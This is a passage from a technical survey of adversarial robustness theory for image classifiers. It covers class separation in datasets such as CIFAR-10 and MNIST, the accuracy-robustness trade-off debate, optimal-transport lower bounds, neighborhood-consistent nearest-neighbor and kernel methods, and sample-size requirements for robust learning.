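The last column is the value to compare with the perturbation radius, since each image needs its own margin. It is 1.5 times the usual radius on SVHN, 3.4 times on CIFAR-10, 3.7 times on MNIST and 18 times on Restricted ImageNet, where the usual radius is very small.

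These figures leave out a few images. One picture appears twice in the SVHN training set, labeled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and two other images with different labels are very close because one is obviously mislabeled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images for these reasons. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three pictures that each appear both as a cat and as a dog, along with two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes in both datasets is zero, so strictly speaking neither dataset is r-separated at any radius, although so few images hardly affect robust accuracy.

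The smallest distance also depends on a single pair of images. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the closest one from another class is 0.479, more than twice the minimum.

### A classifier with perfect robust accuracy

The existence theorem assumes that one knows the support of each class, meaning the set of all inputs that can occur with that label. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the support of class $i$, and suppose that different supports are more than $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues give each class the score

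$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^{(i)})}{r}$$

and predict the class with the lowest score, which is the class whose support is closest.

1. If an attacker moves $x$ by a distance $s$, its distance to any support changes by at most $s$, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most $s/r$. A function that changes this slowly is called Lipschitz, with constant $1/r$.
2. An input $x$ of class $y$ lies in the support of $y$, so $f_y(x)=0$. Every other support is more than $2r$ away, so $f_j(x)>2$ for every other class $j$.
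3. After a move of at most $r$, the score of the right class is at most 1 and every other score is still above 1. The prediction stays correct.

This holds for every input that can occur, so robust accuracy at radius $r$ is 1.

The classifier would be 1-NN if the supports consisted of only the training examples. But a support usually contains infinitely many inputs that are missing from any finite sample. Suppose again that positive inputs fill the interval from 0 to 0.4 and negative ones the interval from 0.6 to 1. The classifier in the theorem puts its boundary at 0.5. If the largest positive training example is 0.3 and the smallest negative one is 0.62, the boundary of 1-NN is at 0.46, and a positive input at 0.4 has a robustness radius of only 0.06. The theorem proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't give a way to find it from data.

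### The dispute over an inherent trade-off

Neural networks usually lose some ordinary accuracy when researchers train them to resist attacks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this loss may be unavoidable, and constructed a distribution for which it is. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

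$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move this mean to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, and no attack with a radius below 1 can change its prediction.

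Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If a classifier's accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy at any radius of $2\eta$ or more is at most $p\delta/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.95$ and 99% accuracy, the limit is 19%. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, and a classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right then look like ordinary inputs whose strong feature is misleading, so the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

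Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value, so any input can come from either class. Since they found that the classes in image datasets are separated, they conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off. Among the papers that build on this argument, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses the distance between classes to test robustness to corrupted inputs.

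The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a particular benchmark. They write that even then, trained models might depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when training removes them.

Yang and colleagues also dispute a more general claim by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018). *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* calculates that for a quarter of CIFAR-10-like images, any classifier has an adversarial perturbation no longer than a tenth of the image's Euclidean length. The calculation models the images with a neural network that maps 100 random numbers continuously to a picture. All pictures from such a network form one connected set, so its classes cannot have a gap between them, and the existence theorem does not apply. The dispute is over whether real photographs also form a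 connected set. The bound is also too weak to rule out a robust classifier at the usual radius of 0.031. If the pixel values of an image are typically around 0.5, a tenth of its length is about 2.8, while changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives a perturbation of length 1.7.

### Bounds from optimal transport

As further support, Yang and colleagues cite calculations of the lowest robust loss (one minus robust accuracy) that any classifier can reach. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived such a bound for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. Here, a pair of inputs from different classes costs 0 if they are at most $2r$ apart and 1 otherwise. If $C_r$ is the lowest possible average cost, the lowest possible robust loss is

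$$L_r^*=\tfrac12\,(1-C_r).$$

In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) proved the same formula for a slightly different set of classifiers. For a finite sample, the calculation is the matching problem from adversarial pruning. If 500 of 2,000 positive examples can each be paired with a different conflicting negative one, then $C_r=0.75$ and the lowest possible loss is 12.5%. Adversarial pruning would delete 500 of the 4,000 examples, also 12.5%.

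Bhagoji and colleagues applied the bound to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. On CIFAR-10 in the sup norm, the bound was zero up to a radius of 0.2, while no defense at the time had worked beyond 0.1. This agrees with the measured distances but isn't independent evidence, because when no two images of different classes are within $2r$ of each other, there are no pairs to match and the bound is zero.

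The bounds are more informative at radii where conflicts begin. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended them to the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, using Euclidean distance. With more than two classes, a classifier that chooses labels at random can sometimes beat every deterministic one. Suppose the balls around three examples from different classes overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one of the examples, but a randomized one can be correct half the time on each by choosing with equal probability between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap.

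Conflicts among more than two images made little difference at moderate radii. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but including them did not change the bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also leaves out conflicts among many classes to make the calculation fast enough. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to other measures of error, such as the cross-entropy used to train neural networks.

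Dai and colleagues compared their bounds with the best models with mathematically guaranteed robustness. On CIFAR-10, these models had a robust loss of 60% at a radius of 1 and 80% at a radius of 2, while the lower bound was 0 at both radii. The second zero must be rounded, because the closest training images of different classes are only 2.83 apart and therefore conflict at a radius of 2. The difference is still large, but it does not show how much better a trained classifier could do on new images, because the bound allows a classifier to be designed around the images it is tested on.

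### Why a gap in a sample can mislead

Adding images to a sample can reduce the smallest distance between classes but cannot increase it. In the 4,000 CIFAR-10 images used by Bhagoji and colleagues, images of different classes were all at least 0.4 apart. Among all 50,000 training images, which cover ten classes instead of two, the smallest distance is 0.212. Park, Kim and colleagues later measured CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024). Its closest training images of different classes are 0.067 apart, barely more than the 0.062 needed at the usual radius. They also list a smallest Euclidean distance of zero for CIFAR-100, which means that some identical images have different labels, so the 0.067 figure must leave out some images.

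As a control, Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labeled training images fell to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but both values are still more than twice the usual radius. The existence theorem therefore gives a classifier with perfect robust accuracy on these randomly labeled training sets too, although nobody can predict random labels for new images. Images are this far apart in the sup norm because two images almost always differ a lot in at least one of their many pixel values.

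Data from the example of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Suppose 50,000 inputs are drawn from their distribution, with the numbers used above. A short calculation shows that all pairs with different labels are almost certain to be more than 4 apart in the sup norm, because each pair differs in 10,000 noisy features. A perturbation radius of 0.06 requires a gap of only 0.12. Relative to the radius, this sample is better separated than any of the four image datasets, yet no classifier with 99% accuracy on the distribution can have robust accuracy above 19%. The measurements therefore cannot show that images differ from this example in the way the argument requires.

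Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and do not imply perfect robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that even if the supports come close together, close pairs are so rare that none appear in the test sets, so they still expect high accuracy and robustness there. But a sample of the Tsipras distribution also contains no close pairs, and a classifier chosen before the test set is drawn still faces the trade-off. The conclusion does follow if the samples are assumed to represent the supports well, but it then rests entirely on that assumption.

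They also trained neural networks with access to the test images, and these reached at least 99.9% robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 against their attack. This is good evidence that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, but it doesn't show whether any method could learn one from the training images alone. Human vision may be a better reason to expect that robust and accurate classifiers exist, since small pixel changes rarely confuse people. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks.

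### Pixel distance and visual similarity

Even a real gap between classes in pixel space would not make every perturbation within it harmless. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a change of 16/255, or 0.063, in the sup norm that makes a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. A random change of the same size has no visible meaning. The paper also cites evidence that changes of 25/255, or 0.098, can reliably mislead people who label CIFAR-10 images.

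That is less than the 0.106 in the table. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 0.106 would have to keep the original label even when people see something else. The usual radius of 0.031 is much smaller, so this objection applies mainly to the extra robustness that the measured distances seem to allow. Yang and colleagues warn that changes of bounded size cover only a small portion of possible attacks, and that work on curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security".

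### Nearest neighbors on separated images

Nearest-neighbor classification needs a training example of the right class close to the input, as well as a gap between classes. Park and colleagues tested 1-NN on these images using sup-norm distance. It correctly labeled 78.9% of test images on MNIST, but only 18.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 4.5% on CIFAR-100. With Euclidean distance, accuracy rose to 96.9% on MNIST and 35.5% on CIFAR-10.

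The random-label experiment is some evidence of this failure. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. If images of the same class were usually much closer to each other than to images of other classes, random labels would have reduced this distance considerably.

Park and colleagues propose an additional condition, alignment, which requires any two examples of the same class to be closer together than any two examples of different classes. When it holds, 1-NN is always right. None of their datasets meets the condition, and they conclude, disagreeing with Yang and colleagues, that the trade-off is inherent in the images. But the condition is much stricter than necessary, because 1-NN only needs one example of the right class to be closer than every example of the other classes.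 On MNIST, 1-NN gets 96.9% right even though some images of the same digit are more than 13 apart in Euclidean distance and the closest test and training images of different digits are 2.8 apart.

Low accuracy for 1-NN also doesn't establish a trade-off for other classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network that labeled 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the pixels contain far more information about the class than sup-norm distances to the training images do.

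## 2021: robustness radii that vary with the distance between classes

In CIFAR-10, the average training image is more than twice as far from the other classes as the closest image is. A single perturbation radius has to be small enough for the closest images, so it is generally much smaller than the others would allow. At NeurIPS 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed a target classifier whose robustness at each input depends on the distance to the other class. Nearest neighbors and some kernel classifiers converge to it, but under stricter conditions than they need for accuracy alone.

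### What a single radius costs

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that no learning method can approach both the best accuracy and the best robust accuracy if the perturbation radius is too large for the data. They use two equally likely inputs that have different labels and are less than one radius apart. A classifier that labels both correctly is robust at neither. The highest possible robust accuracy is 50%, and reaching it requires giving both inputs the same label.

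A small radius has a different drawback, which they illustrate with four points in the plane. Two points on the left have heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two on the right have heights 0.9 and 2. In each pair, the lower point belongs to one class and the upper point to the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust at every radius below 0.1, the largest margin the left pair allows, but it is also only 0.1 from the lower point on the right. Raising the boundary to 1.45 on the right would give both points there a margin of 0.55, yet robust accuracy at any radius below 0.1 is 100% for both boundaries.

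Chowdhury and Urner also bounded the accuracy lost by using a single radius. Let $\Phi(r)$ be the share of inputs within $r$ of the Bayes-optimal classifier's boundary, with the boundary halfway between the classes wherever there is a gap. They proved that the accuracy of any r-optimal classifier is within $\Phi(r)$ of the optimum. On r-separated data, $\Phi(r)$ is zero. If inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the label changes at 0.5, then $\Phi(r)=2r$, and only a radius of 0.005 or less is guaranteed to lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

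### Copying the label of the nearest possible input

Ordinary accuracy determines the Bayes-optimal classifier's labels only where inputs can occur. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give every other point the Bayes-optimal label of the nearest possible input, and call the result the neighborhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier. On separated data, it is the classifier from Yang and colleagues' existence theorem, which predicts the class whose support is closest. Their definition also covers touching classes and uncertain labels.

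To measure robustness, they replace the ball around each input with a region that depends on the data. Let $\eta(x)$ again be the probability of a positive label. For an input $x$ with $\eta(x)>\frac12$, let $N$ be the set of possible inputs with $\eta\le\frac12$. The region of $x$ is

$$V_x=\{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x,x')<\mathrm{dist}(x',N)\},$$

and the definition for negative inputs mirrors this one. An input with $\eta(x)=\frac12$ has only itself as its region. If the nearest point of $N$ is at distance $D$ from $x$, the region contains every point within $D/2$ of $x$ and may extend much further on the side away from $N$. The classifier gives the whole region the label of $x$, so its robust accuracy over these regions equals the highest possible ordinary accuracy.

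Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on a collection of regions that are all strictly larger, which is a weak kind of maximality. Suppose positive inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and negative inputs fill the interval from 2 to 3. The boundary lies at 1.5, but the region of the input 0.5 ends at 1.25, because points beyond that are closer to 2 than to 0.5. The regions of all inputs except 1 and 2 could be extended to 1.5 without any loss. The theorem holds only if the classifier must also be robust on the regions of 1 and 2, although these two inputs have probability zero and do not affect robust accuracy.

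The regions determine the classifier except at points equally far from both classes. Together, the regions of each class's inputs contain every point closer to that class than to the other, so any classifier that is correct throughout all the regions agrees with this one at every such point.

However, a different classifier can be better when measured by robustness radius. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0, which is in the negative class, and $-10$ and 1, which are in the positive class. The boundaries are then at $-5$ and 0.5. Moving the left boundary to $-0.6$ increases the robustness radius at $-10$ from 5 to 9.4 and leaves it at 0.5 for the other two inputs.

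A more practical objection is that an attacker's reach does not depend on the data. In the earlier striped example, this classifier has perfect robust accuracy over its own regions, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can fool it on every input, and always predicting "positive" does much better. If the attacker's radius is known, the r-optimal classifier is the better target. Chowdhury and Urner argue for varying radii on the grounds that a changed prediction is justified where the true label also changes. Their argument is convincing when the true label of the altered input is what matters, but not when an attacker disguises an input whose true label stays the same.

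### Why k has to grow faster than log n

A finite sample does not determine the boundary exactly, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shrink the regions slightly. For $0<\kappa<1$, let

$$V_x^\kappa=\{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x,x')<\kappa\,\mathrm{dist}(x',N)\}.$$

This region contains every point whose distance from $x$ is less than $\kappa D/(1+\kappa)$, which is $D/11$ for $\kappa=0.1$ and $D/3$ for $\kappa=0.5$. A method is neighborhood consistent if, for every distribution and every $\kappa<1$, its robust accuracy over these regions approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy as the sample grows.

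They proved that $k$-NN is neighborhood consistent if $k/n$ goes to zero and $k/\log n$ goes to infinity. It can fail to be neighborhood consistent if $k$ is of order $\log n$ or less. Their counterexample has inputs evenly spread between 0 and 1, with $\eta(x)=x$, so the Bayes-optimal label is negative below 0.5.

With a million training examples, $\ln n$ is 13.8, so we take $k=13$. About 50,000 examples lie between 0.30 and 0.35, enough for about 3,800 separate groups of 13 neighbors. Each label there has at least a 30% chance of being positive, so each group has at least a 6.2% chance of a positive majority. About 240 or more groups will therefore have the wrong majority by chance. Each of these groups is exactly the 13 nearest neighbors of some point, and $k$-NN predicts "positive" at that point. With $\kappa=0.5$, the region of an input at 0.30 runs from 0.10 to 0.37 and contains all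 of these points.

Ordinary accuracy tolerates a few wrong votes, but robustness over a region does not. At distance $\Delta$ from 0.5, a group of $k$ neighbors votes wrongly with a probability of roughly $(1-4\Delta^2)^{k/2}$. If $k=C\ln n$, this is a power of $n$, and the number of groups grows almost in proportion to $n$. Wrong groups therefore keep appearing wherever

$$-\frac{C}{2}\ln(1-4\Delta^2)<1.$$

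For $C=1$ this holds nearly everywhere, between 0.035 and 0.965. For $C=10$ it holds between 0.29 and 0.71, and for $C=100$ between 0.43 and 0.57. A larger constant narrows the band, but the band disappears in the limit only if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues required a $k$ of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ for a different target, the robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier at a fixed radius. They left open whether $k$ had to be so large. The 2021 proof suggests that a smaller $k$ is enough, because it uses a region's shape only to ensure that the voting neighbors of every point in the region have a clear majority label, so it also works for balls of fixed radius.

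This improves the growth rate but doesn't give a usable $k$ for images. By Hoeffding's inequality, if each label in a group favors the right class by $\Delta$, the group votes wrongly with probability at most $e^{-2k\Delta^2}$. Balls can select about $n^{d+1}$ groups, so ruling out a wrong vote in any of them takes a $k$ of about $(d+1)\ln n/(2\Delta^2)$. For the 13,007 MNIST images of ones and sevens, with 784 pixels and $\Delta=0.2$, that is about 93,000 neighbors, seven times the size of the training set.

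None of this applies to separated classes with certain labels, where $k=1$ is enough. No neighborhood can vote wrongly by chance, so the nearest example only has to come from the right class. By the triangle inequality, 1-NN is right throughout $V_x^\kappa$ if a training example of the right class lies within

$$t\le D\,\frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

of $x$. For $\kappa=0.5$, this distance is $D/3$. Inputs far from the other class thus need only a sparse sample around them. The classes don't even need a minimum gap. If the label changes with certainty at 0.5, almost every input still has a positive $D$, and the robust accuracy of 1-NN over these regions approaches 100%.

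### Splitting numbers and kernels

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri derived the result for $k$-NN from a theorem about all weight functions. Let $r_p(x)$ again be the smallest radius at which a ball around $x$ contains a share $p$ of all inputs. A weight function is neighborhood consistent on a distribution if it meets four conditions for some sequence of positive integers $t_n$:

1. It is consistent in the ordinary sense.
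2. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, $E\big[\sup_x\sum_i w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)>r_p(x)\}\big]\to0$.
3. $E\big[t_n\sup_x\max_i w_i(x)\big]\to0$.
4. $E\big[\log T(W,S)/t_n\big]\to0$.

Condition 2 makes the vote local, at a scale that adjusts to the data, since $r_p(x)$ is small where inputs are dense and large in the middle of a wide gap. Condition 3 prevents any $t_n$ examples from deciding the vote. In condition 4, $T(W,S)$ is the splitting number, which counts the different sets of the form

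$$\{i : \mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\le\alpha,\ w_i(x)\ge\beta\}$$

as $x$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary. For $k$-NN with 100 training examples on a line, every such set consists of consecutive examples. The splitting number is therefore 5,051 (including the empty set), while 100 examples have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

The proof relies on the rule that weights must not depend on labels. Given the positions of the training examples, all the sets are fixed and the labels are still independent random draws. If every example in a set of more than $t_n$ examples has a probability above $\frac12+\Delta$ of being labeled positive, a wrong majority is exponentially unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality. There are few enough sets that the majorities are almost certainly right in all such sets at once. This extends to weighted votes because, when the examples are sorted by their weight at a point, the weighted vote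 is a combination of unweighted votes among the heaviest example, the two heaviest, the three heaviest and so on. The votes with more than $t_n$ voters are right, and conditions 2 and 3 ensure that the rest cannot change the outcome.

For $k$-NN, the largest weight is $1/k$ and $\log T$ is of order $d\log n$. If $t_n$ is about $\sqrt{dk\log n}$, conditions 3 and 4 both require $\sqrt{d\log n/k}$ to go to zero.

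For a kernel classifier, the theorem requires a decreasing kernel $K$ with a finite integral over the input space, a bandwidth $h$ that goes to zero while $nh^d$ goes to infinity, and the condition from 2020 that $K(cu)/K(u)$ goes to zero for every $c>1$. The new requirement is that, for every distance $x\ge0$,

$$\frac{n}{\log n}\,K\!\left(\frac{x}{h}\right)\to\infty.$$

This keeps enough examples influential even at points far from all of them. For the Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth $h$ must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. At that limiting rate, halving the bandwidth would require going from a thousand examples to a trillion. The 2020 theorem allowed the bandwidth to shrink at any speed on separated data whose labels are certain. Histograms fail here, as before, because empty cells have no meaningful label.

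### An experiment with two kernels

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested kernel classifiers on two circles in the plane. Positive inputs, 70% of the total, lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Negative inputs lie on a circle of radius 0.2 around $(0.5,0)$, inside the first. The distance from an input to the other circle ranges from 0.3 to 1.3. Each label is wrong with probability 20%, so the best possible accuracy is 80%.

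They compared an exponential kernel, $K(u)=e^{-u}$, with a polynomial one, $K(u)=1/(1+u^2)$, and searched each region on a grid with spacing 0.01. With the exponential kernel, robust accuracy approached 80% for $\kappa=0.1$, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for larger $\kappa$. With the polynomial kernel, ordinary accuracy was good, but robust accuracy did not converge and was lower for larger $\kappa$. Each value is an average over three trials with only 20 test points each.

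The two kernels also had different bandwidths, $1/(10\sqrt{\log n})$ for the exponential kernel and $1/(10n^{1/3})$ for the polynomial one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel. With 10,000 examples, the bandwidths are 0.033 and 0.005. The polynomial kernel's vote therefore depends mainly on far fewer examples, and label noise can more easily reverse it. A calculation shows that the polynomial kernel's boundary converges to a circle of radius 0.525 around $(0.35,0)$, which doesn't cut into any region with $\kappa$ up to 0.57. With enough examples, the polynomial kernel should therefore reach 80% on this dataset for all three values of $\kappa$, and its failure probably came from the narrow bandwidth.

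The exponential kernel did better than the theorem can explain. Its bandwidth satisfies the new requirement in the limit, but at a distance of 1 the expression exceeds 1 only for samples larger than about $10^{47}$. The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

### Adding examples instead of removing them

Chowdhury and Urner independently arrived at almost the same target, which they call the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. Under their definition of robustness, a classifier fails at an input if it gets the label wrong, or if its label changes within the largest ball around the input on which the target's label is constant.

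Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri studied when existing methods converge on unchanged training data, whereas Chowdhury and Urner change the data. For each training example, they measure the distance $\rho$ to the nearest example with a different label, draw random points from the ball of radius $c\rho$ around the original example, and add these points to the training data with that example's label. If $c\le\frac12$, balls of different classes cannot overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between their centers. This avoids the conflicts that adversarial training with a fixed radius created in the 2019 experiments.

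They proved that, if labels are certain, 1-NN trained on the augmented data still approaches perfect accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that augmentation makes 1-NN more robust, and on small samples it can make it less robust. Suppose there is one positive example at 0 and one negative at 1, and augmentation adds a positive at 0.45 and a negative at 1.4. The boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.725, and the margin of the original negative example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.275. The method also depends on reliable labels. With label noise, the nearest example with a different label gets closer as the sample grows, so the radii of the balls shrink toward zero. Neighborhood-consistent $k$-NN avoids this by averaging over many labels.

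Chowdhury and Urner tested their method on small neural networks with $c=\frac23$, which is above the safe limit. On a synthetic dataset of sine curves, their augmentation lowered the error from 10.4% to 3.8%, while the best fixed radius gave 7.1%. The share of inputs that failed their robustness test fell from 29% to 14%. Their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on all six small real datasets, but the network without augmentation was more robust on two of them, Heart Disease and Parkinsons. They tested robustness with ten random points per input instead of an attack, so the true failure rates may be higher. Chowdhury and Urner developed the proposal further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

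### Other work on individual radii

Neural-network researchers had already begun to vary the radius. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes max-margin adversarial training, which chooses a perturbation size for each training example, and customized adversarial training, which has the same aim. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that both methods still use balls and that the work on them is largely empirical. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a cruder scheme. It ranks training examples by a geometric property of their perturbations, then trains on fully perturbed inputs for the upper half and unaltered inputs for the rest. Using only these two sizes saves time because intermediate sizes would require new adversarial examples.

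*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) analyzes guarantees whose radius depends on both the training sample and the test input. It assumes that the true labeling rule belongs to a known class. A prediction can then be reliable only where all the rules in that class that fit the training data agree.

One can also keep a fixed radius and choose among the r-optimal classifiers, which can differ in ordinary accuracy. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives further examples of such differences and suggests that choosing carefully could reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also uses a single attack radius in its theory.

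## How many samples separated data requires: results from 2018 to 2026

On r-separated data, 1-NN approaches 100% robust accuracy at every radius below $r$ as the sample grows, but the r-consistency theorem of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri does not give the number of examples required. Later work found that a number exponential in the dimension is enough. On some separated data, no method can learn a robust classifier from far fewer examples, even though an accurate one requires no training data. Two proofs from 2026 seem to conflict with this, because they show that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case.

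### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a task in which a single training example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $g$ is standard normal noise in $d$ dimensions. The learner does not know the vector $\theta$, whose Euclidean length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level $\sigma$ can be of order $d^{1/4}$, far larger than the signal in any one feature.

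From one example $(x_1,y_1)$, the learner computes $w=y_1x_1$ and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or $-1$, and $\sigma=5$. The score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so accuracy is about 99.99%. An attacker who can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. The entries are mostly noise, and their absolute values sum to about 40,700. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, and robust accuracy is only 47%.

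Using the true $\theta$ in place of $w$ gives a robust classifier, because the average score is still 10,000, the standard deviation is 500, and the attack lowers the score by only 2,500. The learner can get closer to $\theta$ by averaging $y_ix_i$ over several examples, and three are enough for 99% robust accuracy here. With a million features, and $\sigma$ raised to 15.8 so that one example still gives about the same standard accuracy, reaching 99% robust accuracy takes 15 examples.

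Schmidt and colleagues proved that order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for any constant $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. To prove the lower bound, they draw the entries of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $\bar z$ with entries of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. Given these examples, new positive inputs are normally distributed around $\bar z$, and new negative ones around $-\bar z$ with the same spread. If no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier is right half the time. The largest of $d$ normal entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times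 the typical size, so this attack works while $n$ is below roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\ln d)$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, this gives the lower bound.

The two normal distributions overlap, so the data is not r-separated, but the overlap barely affects the result. In the numerical example, one could discard every input for which $y\,(\theta\cdot x)$ is below 5,000, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. Any two remaining inputs of different classes differ by at least 10,000 in $\theta\cdot x$. The absolute values of $\theta$'s entries sum to 10,000, so the two inputs must differ by at least 1 in some feature. The remaining data is therefore r-separated in the sup norm for every r below 0.5, but no realistic sample would look different, and the learner still needs the additional examples.

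The number of extra samples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model from the same paper, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with $y\theta_i$ slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers still need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first replaces every feature with its sign undoes all perturbations smaller than 1, so one example also gives it 99% robust accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of images a neural network needed to become robust on that dataset, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

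### How densely examples must cover each class

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied sample size geometrically, by asking how close every possible input must be to some training example. They compared 1-NN with an idealized form of adversarial training. Let $R$ again be the distance from the data to the best possible boundary. The idealized learner correctly labels every point within $R$ of each training example, but may label points outside these balls arbitrarily. If every possible input has a training example of its class within $\delta$, an attacker who moves an input by $\varepsilon$ may place it as far as $\delta+\varepsilon$ from that example. The idealized learner therefore needs $\delta\le R-\varepsilon$. For 1-NN, $\delta\le2(R-\varepsilon)$ is enough, by the earlier margin calculation.

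This factor of 2 in distance can become a large factor in the number of examples. Suppose the two classes fill parallel flat sheets of dimension $k$ that lie 2 apart, so that $R=1$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the requirements in Euclidean distance are

$$\delta\le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{ for 1-NN},\qquad \delta\le\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for the idealized learner.}$$

If the sheets are squares with sides of length 10, a grid of 50 examples on each sheet puts every input within 1 of an example. 1-NN then withstands all perturbations up to 0.75. With the same examples, the idealized learner has no guaranteed robustness, because even the smallest perturbation can move the inputs furthest from the examples outside every ball. It would need about 114 examples per sheet, 2.3 times as many as 1-NN, to withstand perturbations up to 0.75. The factor would be 62 on ten-dimensional sheets,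 and it is at least $2^{k/2}$ on $k$-dimensional sheets.

1-NN does better because it labels every point in space. When the examples densely cover a sheet, the region closest to each example is narrow along the sheet but extends far out from it. A ball extends equally far in every direction, and each added dimension gives the attacker another direction in which to leave it. For a square sheet in 784 dimensions, 50 balls of radius 1 cover the sheet, but covering every point within distance 1 of it takes at least 12,500 such balls.

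The idealized learner is a pessimistic model, since a real network does not label the space between the balls arbitrarily. The theorem therefore describes what correct labels near the training examples guarantee on their own, not how many images adversarial training needs. The result for 1-NN does not assume an idealized learner. It also shows that the necessary density, and therefore the number of examples, depends on the dimension $k$ of the region the data occupies and not on the number of features $d$.

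### A sufficient sample for 1-NN

A random sample can leave parts of a class uncovered, so a covering condition does not yet give a sample size. Prach and Lampert closed this gap in a paper posted in December 2024 and published in 2025. Suppose the features lie between 0 and 1 and the data is r-separated in the sup norm. They proved that with

$$n\ \ge\ 37\,\Big\lceil\frac1r\Big\rceil^{d}$$

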